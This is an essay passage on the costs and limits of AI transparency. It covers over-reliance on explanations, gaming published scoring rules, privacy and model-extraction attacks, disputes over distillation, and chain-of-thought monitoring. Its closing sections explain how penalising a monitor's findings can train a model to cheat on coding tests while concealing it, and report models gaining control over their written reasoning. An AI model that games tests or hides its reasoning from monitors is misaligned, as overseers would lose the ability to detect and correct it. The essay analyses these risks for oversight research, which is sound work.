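Much of the early evidence for explanations came from studies in which the AI did better alone than with a person. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight studies in which explanations had seemed to help, and found this in all eight. In one of them, people told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%.

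Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% with the confidence score, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Explanations brought no significant improvement on any task, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong,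 perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

The content of an explanation also matters. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which re-analyzes two earlier experiments, concludes that highlighting words in a sentiment task gave people little information they lacked. Most people can already tell an angry review from a happy one. Few know which words are typical of deceptive text, and when the task was to detect it, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions.

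Explanations can also do harm by distracting people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each apartment. Only some participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Those shown a simple model with two weights were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people using an eight-fact model with hidden weights followed theirs.

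One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the weight that caused the mistake was on their screen. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers kept people from noticing the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference among participants who were shown a message that the apartment was unusual. The participants were laypeople using one simple model, and professional valuers might have noticed the bathrooms unprompted.

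### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain a decision fluently and answer follow-up questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people decide on loans. Each of 306 participants judged ten applications alone, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some got the advice without an explanation. Others could explore the reasons for it through a dashboard of charts, a scripted chatbot, or an assistant running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

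| Explanation | Switched when the advice was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the advice was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group would have done better by always following the advice. All the explanations made people defer more. Those who talked to the GPT-4 assistant gave up their own correct answer about nine times in ten. They also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes, compared with 22 for people without explanations. Among the groups given explanations, they had the poorest grasp of which facts most influenced the model. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something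 better than they do.

A chain of thought looks even more like an account of how the system reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which the model had got wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the full chain of thought accepted 75% and 54%, and those who saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74% and 58%. The abstract says both increased acceptance whether or not the answer was right, but with the chain of thought, acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. With only 25 people in each group, the four-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers with the one-sided explanation could easily be chance.

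In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the chain of thought. But a different model wrote that explanation after DeepSeek-R1 had already answered.

Readers also miss some faults more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral judgement each, about a picture and a short scenario, together with the model's supposed reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning. When it contradicted itself, 69% of readers reported an error, compared with 66% when it included an invented detail and only 39% when it skipped an important step. When the reasoning was sound, 16% still reported an error. Skipped steps were also the most common fault in unaltered model reasoning. Confident wording, such as "definitely", cut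 the odds that a reader would report an error by almost 40%, but hardly changed how much readers said they trusted the system. A company that only surveyed users about trust would miss this effect.

The largest recent synthesis seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause and effect, and the same pattern would appear if explanations merely led people to rely more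 on an AI that was better at the task than they were.

### Reasons with nothing in them

Weller worries that an empty explanation might persuade people as well as a real one, citing Langer's photocopier experiment, in which an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one for a small favour. When the researcher asked a larger favour, with more pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference. With either no reason or an empty one, 24% of people agreed, compared with 42% who heard a real reason. In a partial replication published in 1985, the psychologist Valerie Folkes found that people weighed the reason even for small favours, and were less willing to help when the asker could have avoided the problem.

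The experiment suggests that an empty reason can persuade people when little is at stake and they are barely listening. But people at the photocopier were deciding whether to be polite, whereas a loan officer has to decide whether a score is correct. If empty explanations mislead her, they probably do so in routine work, when she has hundreds of small loans to approve and little time for each.

### Can accurate information be manipulative?

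Some scholars go further and argue that even accurate disclosure can manipulate people. Wang made this case in 2022 using the FICO credit score, which over 90% of American lenders use. Borrowers can find out what the score rewards, such as paying bills on time. They adapt to these standards and gradually come to see them as natural, so they stop asking whether the score is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders profit from this self-discipline. Wang concludes that this is manipulation, based on an account in which manipulators exploit people's weaknesses to steer them towards the manipulators' own ends.

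Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, agrees that transparency can be manipulative but thinks Wang gives the wrong reason. Klenk doubts that following norms and treating them as objective is a weakness, because people everywhere do it. Klenk also doesn't think disclosure makes an unfair score worse, since the score was already unfair and nobody has shown that borrowers would challenge it sooner if they knew less about it. The account that Wang borrows requires manipulation to be hidden, so exploiting a weakness isn't enough. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits a weakness, but this isn't manipulation on that account.

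Klenk proposes that an influence is manipulative when someone chooses it because it works, not because it will show people the reasons they have. Suppose a company explains its algorithm in a video. The video is manipulative if the company chose that format only to win goodwill, even if viewers happen to learn something, but not if it chose video because people learn well from it.

Klenk's objection to Wang is strong as far as the evidence goes, but it leaves open whether publishing a score's rules makes people less likely to contest the score, which would have to be tested. Klenk's definition fits a deployer who tests several true explanations and keeps the one that sells the most loans. But the definition depends on the deployer's motives, which a borrower can't tell from an explanation. It also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. In the study by He and colleagues, participants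 over-relied even though the researchers weren't trying to sell anything, so a well-meaning bank has to test its explanations too.

### What reduces over-reliance

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who were then shown its weights corrected its mistakes as well as the other participants did. But everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues also decided first, and most of those who saw explanations still abandoned correct answers. Deciding first gives people an answer to compare with the tool's, but it doesn't show them which is right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes the research on designs that force people to think before accepting advice, and reports that they may reduce over-reliance but require effort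 from users.

Showing a confidence score is simpler than explaining an answer, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people were as accurate with the score alone as with a score and an explanation. The researchers also tested adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. A confidence score gives no warning of mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

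Palod and colleagues had some success with explanations that argued both for and against an answer. Participants who read them accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for participants who saw only the answer. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a larger study would have to confirm the difference.

Explanations may help more when people can check them easily, and opening a cited page is easier than verifying a long argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. However, citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. In the *PaperTrail* (2026) experiment, 26 people used an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in a language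 model's answers about research papers. They trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. Time pressure may partly explain this, as several participants made few edits.

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system trained on decisions people had made after reading explanations. With its help, people told AI-written texts from human-written ones with 63.8% accuracy. None of the five other kinds of explanation raised accuracy on the AI-written texts above 50%. When the researchers had a language model act as a participant, it scored 76.4% with explanations from before the training, while real people did little better than chance. A developer who tested those explanations on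 a model instead of on people would have badly overestimated how much they help people.

People may also need to find out when the tool was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback they did better by 0.30, but that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its uncertainty range includes zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every question, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score.

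Feedback is also scarce in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the people she turned down would have repaid. A bank could have her practise on old loans with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and compare how many of those errors she catches with and without the explanation.

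## Who can exploit what a transparent system reveals?

An explanation that helps a loan officer catch a model's mistakes also shows applicants what the model rewards, and may help a rival lender copy the model. Bulgaria passed a law in 2016 requiring much of its government software to be open source. Weller warned that if a government published all its algorithms and data, people would find the rules easier to game and companies would have less reason to develop new systems.

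### Gaming a published rule

Strategic classification means sorting people who can change their details in response to the sorting rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant can change their own details before Jury applies it, but every change takes money or effort.

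Suppose a bank scores applicants out of 100 and sets the pass mark at 60, since those who score 60 or more are good risks. Raising one's score costs 1 unit per point, and passing is worth 5 units. An applicant at 57 therefore spends 3 units to gain 5. At 55 the cost equals the gain, so if applicants who would break even also raise their scores, everyone who starts at 55 or above passes.

A bank that foresees this can raise the mark to 65. Only people who start at 60 or above then find it worth making up the missing points, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted. But the applicant at 60 must spend five units to get a loan she already deserved. Since the loan is worth five units to her, she ends up no better off than if the bank had refused her. If there is one applicant at each whole score, those from 60 to 64 spend 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 units in total, the same amount that those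 from 55 to 59 would have spent with the mark at 60. Raising the mark therefore shifts all the spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines *social burden* as the average cost to qualified people of passing, and criticises earlier work for looking only at accuracy. In the example, the total cost to the 41 applicants from 60 to 100 is 15 units, so the social burden is about 0.37 units per applicant.

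The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to raise their scores. Suppose some applicants must spend 2 units to gain each point, so they can gain at most 2.5 points. With the mark at 65, the bank turns away qualified applicants at 60, 61 and 62. If it lowers the mark to 62.5 to admit them, it also admits unqualified people who start at 57.5 or above and spend only 1 unit per point. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) studies this kind of conflict and points out that an institution can rarely set different rules for different groups, especially when the law protects those groups.

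The bank in the example could find the right mark because it knew how much each point cost. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute nearly optimal rules for certain kinds of cost. They also proved that, for costs in general, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method always works.

Keeping the mark secret would be a simpler solution if nobody found out, but former employees and paid advisers may know roughly where it is. An applicant at 57 whose cousin works at the bank can spend 3 units and pass, while an applicant at 59 with no such contact fails. Publishing the mark removes that advantage.

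Secrecy also discourages changes that the bank should welcome. In the model, people are judged by the details they started with, so every change counts as manipulation. In real lending, paying off a debt may make a borrower less likely to default, but borrowing from her brother for a week to make her balance look healthy does not. If the applicant at 57 raises her score to 60 by paying off debts, she has become a good risk, and a bank that has moved its mark to 65 will wrongly refuse her.

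The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for signals that people can easily fake, such as the patterns a bank uses to spot fraud, and weak for facts that people can't change. For example, the three CORELS rules for predicting arrests use only sex, age and prior offences, which a defendant can't change before a hearing.

### Leaking the data and the model

Explanations can also reveal information about the people whose records a developer used to train a model. In a *membership inference* attack, someone who already has a person's details tries to find out whether that person's record was in the training data. If the model detects a disease, the answer may show that the person probably has it, as *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Such attacks often exploit overfitting, in which a model fits its training records more closely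 than new ones.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) found that explanations can help an attacker tell whether a record was in a model's training data. It studied explanations based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each input. The size and spread of the gradients depend on how close a record lies to the boundary between a yes and a no, and this distance can differ between records the model trained on and records it has never seen. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, two refined gradient methods also leaked this information, though generally less than raw gradients did. The survey also reports that a readable model built to imitate a black box can be more vulnerable than the black box.

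Some explanations disclose training data directly by showing the user which training records most influenced a result. Image networks that explain a reading by showing a similar earlier scan also disclose another patient's data.

Researchers are working on defences, including *DeepLeak* (2026), which aims to harden explanations against membership attacks. A bank can also limit the risk by controlling who gets explanations. An applicant who receives one explanation of why she was refused learns very little about anyone else. An open web service that explains its output for any record a stranger submits is much riskier.

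A rival may want the model itself. Take a logistic regression that scores borrowers on three facts. It has four unknowns, a starting value b and three weights:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where p is the probability of repayment. If the lender reports p precisely, a rival can submit four suitably different made-up applications and solve the four equations. If the lender also lists the weights as an explanation, one application is enough, because only b is left to find. Withholding explanations thus slows the copier down without necessarily stopping it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes researchers who solved equations in this way to make near-perfect copies of models on services run by Amazon and BigML. Harmful copying remained possible even when the services left out confidence scores.

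### The dispute over distillation

A rival can collect a large language model's answers and train another model to imitate them, even though nobody can work out the original's billions of parameters from a few equations. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

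In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed.

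Written reasoning is especially useful to someone copying a model because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security in which student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries of it. Laboratories hide raw chains of thought partly for this reason, although O’Shei objects that users then lose an early sign that an agent is going wrong.

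In September, the American government took up the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, described distillation as a common practice, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

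Critics in the West also saw a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who accused it of downloading their books from shadow libraries. This makes it harder for Anthropic to present the dispute as creators against copiers, though it doesn't excuse the fake accounts.

Experts disagree about how much the copying helped. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, or between 1 and 4 billion tokens if all the exchanges were of similar length. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to make this effort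 if it didn't help. It concedes that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who made the estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens, is more sceptical about the effect in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks distilled examples help most early on, when a model is moving into a new field. A growing share of performance now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for solving problems. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also doubts that losing access to American models would hamper Chinese laboratories much.

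Lambert also contradicts the American agencies' statement that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much influence. The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled the data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

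Better defences may provide some evidence about whether distillation matters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. A month later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited an unnamed source who blamed such safeguards for part of the delay to the next flagship model from Z.AI, another of the accused companies. If the source is right, distillation mattered for at least that model. Z.AI still released a smaller model, built on an existing one, that same week.

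Unauthorised copying can harm the public as well as the companies' profits. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, both warn that a copy may gain dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards. But some defences make systems less transparent to honest users. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, so a wrongly suspected customer could get worse answers without knowing it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) investigates ways to rewrite a model's reasoning so that it is less useful for training. Users who rely on the rewritten reasoning to check an answer would not see the model's original text.

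### True information that makes everyone worse off

People can also use accurate information in ways that make each other worse off, even when nobody is trying to cheat or copy. Weller illustrates this with Braess's paradox, a 1968 result about traffic. Six cars travel from S to T through either U or V. A road with x cars on it takes 10x minutes if it runs from S to U or from V to T, and x + 50 minutes if it runs from U to T or from S to V. Three cars take each route, and every trip lasts 83 minutes.

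Another road runs from U to V, with a delay of x + 10 minutes, but none of the drivers knows about it. Suppose a navigation app reveals it. A driver on the U route who cuts across to V takes 10 × 3 + (1 + 10) + 10 × 4 = 81 minutes, which saves her two minutes. But she is now the fourth car on the road from V to T, so the three drivers already going through V take 93 minutes. One of them can reduce that to 92 by also taking the new road, and the traffic then settles with two cars on each of the three routes.

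| Route | Before drivers know of the road | After they know |
|---|---|---|
| S–U–T | 3 cars: 10 × 3 + (3 + 50) = 83 | 2 cars: 10 × 4 + (2 + 50) = 92 |
| S–V–T | 3 cars: (3 + 50) + 10 × 3 = 83 | 2 cars: (2 + 50) + 10 × 4 = 92 |
| S–U–V–T | Not in use | 2 cars: 10 × 4 + (2 + 10) + 10 × 4 = 92 |

No driver can now save time by switching. Someone who gave up the new road and drove straight from U to T, for example, would take 93 minutes. All six lose nine minutes, although the app was right and every driver used the information sensibly.

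In a variation, road works add 30 minutes to the hidden road on half the days. Drivers who know only the odds expect a delay of x + 25 minutes there, so they avoid it and the trip takes 83 minutes. If an app tells them each day whether there are road works, the trip takes 83 minutes on days with road works and 92 on days without, an average of 87.5.

The outcome depends on the number of cars. With two cars, the hidden road would cut each trip from 61 minutes to 52. With six, a toll that drivers valued at just over two minutes could replace secrecy by keeping them off the new road and restoring the 83-minute trips.

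The analogy holds for AI advice when many people get the same information, each uses it for their own benefit, and each person's choice leaves the others worse off. This is true of navigation apps and might be true of GOV-1, the imaginary system that picks people for government jobs. If the government revealed that a year abroad improves an applicant's chances, every applicant might pay for one, and the government would still hire the same number of people. A patient who learns why a network flagged her scan doesn't make anyone else's diagnosis worse. Similarly, a loan applicant who gets an explanation doesn't hurt other applicants, unless the bank has only a fixed sum to lend.

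### Should researchers publish how models work?

Interpretability researchers usually publish their findings so that others can make AI systems safer. Developers might use the same findings to build more capable systems sooner, and other people might use them to remove a model's safeguards.

Much of the debate about this question took place on the internet forum LessWrong in 2023. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argued that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research closed, but left open whether they outweigh the benefits of publishing it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examined two papers, on language-model designs called H3 and Hyena, that drew on published research into *induction heads*, parts of a model that help it continue patterns from earlier in the text. It concluded that the designs probably would not bring advanced AI much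 closer, but that they were a reason to take the risk of publishing more seriously.

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* thought that researchers who had decided not to work on increasing capabilities probably needn't worry about such side effects. Another replied that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had not made that commitment.

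*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, treats the same side effects as a benefit. It says that studying attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text, has led to many fundamental improvements, and it urges researchers to look for more ways to turn analysis into better models. The essay therefore supports the cautious side's factual claim that understanding models can make them more capable. The size of the effect is still in dispute, as is whether faster progress is good.

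The risk to safeguards depends on who can alter the model. An outsider who learns how a company's hosted model refuses dangerous requests can't use that knowledge to modify the model. An open-weight model is more exposed because anyone can download and modify it. But people can already weaken an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, without understanding how the safeguards work, so a published finding may add little risk. Developers also need this knowledge to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

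Keeping the research private would not prevent all of these harms. A company that makes a discovery about its own models can use it to develop its next model faster, whether or not it publishes. If it doesn't publish, university researchers and outside auditors can't use the discovery to check the company's models. The case for holding back a finding is therefore strongest when publishing it would mainly help people outside the company build more capable systems or remove safeguards, and would do little to help anyone detect faults.

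## Does being watched change what a system shows?

Transparency can make information less accurate, as well as helping applicants game a score and rivals copy a model. People who expect strangers to read their reasons may write down different ones, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. Head teachers and employers who know that the public will see their reports and references may write bland ones with almost no information. O'Neill thought that demanding transparency everywhere would probably encourage evasion and half-truths, giving people less reason to trust what they read, even though transparency is usually assumed to build trust.

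### Experts in front of an audience

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), argues that the harm goes further than O'Neill thought. Much of what a doctor or an economist knows makes little sense to someone without the training. When the public demands an explanation for a decision, the expert has to give reasons the public can follow, and these may not be the real ones. In O'Neill's version, the expert makes the same decision and only the record is false. Nguyen also worries that experts who cannot or will not invent reasons will limit themselves to decisions they can justify to outsiders. The record is then accurate, but the public loses the benefit of what the expert knows.

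Charity Navigator, an American watchdog, for years rated charities mainly by how little they spent on running costs. Donors, including Nguyen, thought this was sensible and used the ratings, so charities competed for donations by cutting those costs, until some could not hire the specialists they needed. In *On “Transparency is Surveillance”*, Nguyen also describes a university LGBTQ+ support group that had to justify its budget for a safe space to administrators. Most of them weren't LGBTQ+ and did not see why anyone would need one, because they lacked the experience that the group's reasons came from.

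Nguyen chose cases like Charity Navigator because they show the harm most starkly, and a better measure of charities would have avoided some of it. Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency, since judgements that experts never have to explain can hide bias and corruption as well as skill. Nguyen concludes that people need both trust and transparency, that the two are in lasting tension, and that each case calls for a "painful compromise". Monitoring is most justified when the people being monitored are likely to be corrupt and the overseers are careful, and it is less intrusive when the overseers are experts in the same field.

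### How training can have the same effect

O'Neill's argument applies wherever something favours good-looking reasons over accurate ones. The prospect of complaints does this for a head teacher, and training can do it for a language model, even though the model has no job or reputation to lose.

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a reasoning model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to high scores. If the score depends only on the answer, training rewards the chain of thought only for helping the model reach a high-scoring answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a private space in which a person can think without being punished for "thought crimes". The chain of thought may therefore reveal things that training discourages in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

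Suppose a developer trains a model to write code that passes a set of tests, and the model can pass by solving the problem or by cheating. Passing earns 1 point. The developer adds a monitor, a second AI system that reads the chain of thought, and takes away 1 point whenever the text mentions cheating. With made-up chances of passing, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Chance of passing | Average penalty | Average reward |
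|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 40% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 90% | 1 | −0.1 |
| Cheats and writes nothing suspicious | 90% | 0 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, open and concealed cheating both earn 0.9. With it, open cheating becomes the worst choice and concealed cheating remains the best, so training will tend to favour concealment if the model happens to try it, even if the model has no wish to deceive. The developer sees fewer alarms and may believe that the cheating has stopped.

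The penalty works as intended if the model can't cheat well without planning it in writing. If concealed cheating passed only 30% of the time, solving the problem would earn the most reward. So the danger of training on the written reasoning depends on how much a model can do without writing it down.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor could catch misbehaviour more effectively by reading a model's chain of thought than by watching its actions alone, because the reasoning often openly described what the model was about to do. Davies and Bearman cite this work for its warning that penalising certain content in the chain of thought pushes a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A developer who trains a model against such a monitor therefore risks making the monitor ineffective.

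*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, warns that training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may change the reasoning too. If the people who rate answers also see the reasoning, they may favour answers whose reasoning they like, and later training will pass that preference on to the model. A developer might also use a monitor to find cheating, fix the training tasks and restart training. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

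Korbak and colleagues do not rule out training the reasoning, since doing so might make a model reason more safely. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in behaviour, but they admit that nobody yet knows how much training pressure is too much. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models. Its analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

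Some researchers think training can also push in the other direction. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. The argument uses the identity

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y),

where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y a property that a monitor looks for, such as whether the code cheats. Each term measures how much the reasoning reveals about something else. The developer can raise the left-hand side without labelling any examples of cheating. If training only ever adds information about the output to the reasoning, the first term on the right cannot fall. The weakness is that a model could earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning, which would give a monitor no new information.

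*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including some that lost it through direct pressure from a monitor. The method also discourages a model from giving old phrases new private meanings. However, these were test models with known faults, and a developer whose model hides its reasoning may not know that the model needs this training.

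### Hiding the reasoning to keep it honest

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the raw text is useful for monitoring only if the model can express its thoughts "in unaltered form". The company therefore could not train the model to make its chain of thought comply with company policies or please users, and it did not want users to see reasoning produced without that training.

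OpenAI has said that it might one day check a model's reasoning for signs that it is manipulating the user, for example. Suppose the woman who talks to a chatbot every evening could read its raw reasoning, and found a passage about how to stop her from logging off. She would complain, and a newspaper might too. The company could train the chatbot to behave differently, or it could do something easier and train it to stop writing such passages. If only the company's monitors read the reasoning, nobody outside complains about the wording, so the company is less tempted to polish it.

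This argument has a gap, because showing people the text does not alter it. A company could publish every chain of thought and promise never to train on the reactions. Korbak and colleagues considered letting users see the reasoning so that they could report problems, but feared that companies would respond to legal and reputational risks by making it "look safe". They made no recommendation either way. The case for hiding the reasoning therefore depends on a guess about how companies behave under pressure. OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding it.

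OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning text has disadvantages. One is that outsiders have to take the company's word for what the text contains and whether anyone has trained it to look good. Willison objected to the decision as a developer who builds on such models, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's published monitorability scores without the raw reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of the data and code behind OpenAI's tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Outsiders can now examine the tests, but they still need access to the reasoning of the model they want to check.

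Davies and Bearman propose a compromise in which developers give raw chains of thought to qualified third parties, such as accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Several developers have already done this with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms. Nguyen's argument supports this arrangement because expert readers are less likely to demand that odd-looking reasoning sound nicer, and they can notice when a developer has altered it that way.

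Davies and Bearman also want developers to publish monitorability scores, but developers could start optimizing for the scores, as charities did with Charity Navigator's ratings. Davies and Bearman don't specify a test, partly to make the scores harder to game. OpenAI drew considerable criticism for disclosing that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Other companies could also learn from the episode to disclose less.

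*Beyond Training* (2026) records that three companies gave developers different access to their models' thinking in May 2026. OpenAI supplied summaries and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic had settings for showing the full text, a summary or nothing, with nothing as the default for its Fable and Mythos models. Google let developers view the model's thinking beside its response in one of its consoles.

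Models with downloadable weights usually reveal all their reasoning, although Ronacher (2026) remarks in *What Is Reasoning* that it can be long and confusing. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI offers its open-weight models' raw reasoning for analysis and safety research, but tells developers not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions.

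A company can polish the summary of a model's reasoning without changing the reasoning. A loan officer who reads a summary of why a model rated an applicant as risky cannot tell what the summary left out.

### What models now leave unwritten

Hiding a model's chain of thought from users protects it from their complaints, but it can become less informative even without complaints. The evidence was fairly reassuring at the end of 2025, when OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable" and saw no meaningful decline in monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told that someone was monitoring them.

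That changed within months. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found in September that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning substantially more than earlier models could. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for text length. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that control to mislead anyone, but it would probably need that control to do so.

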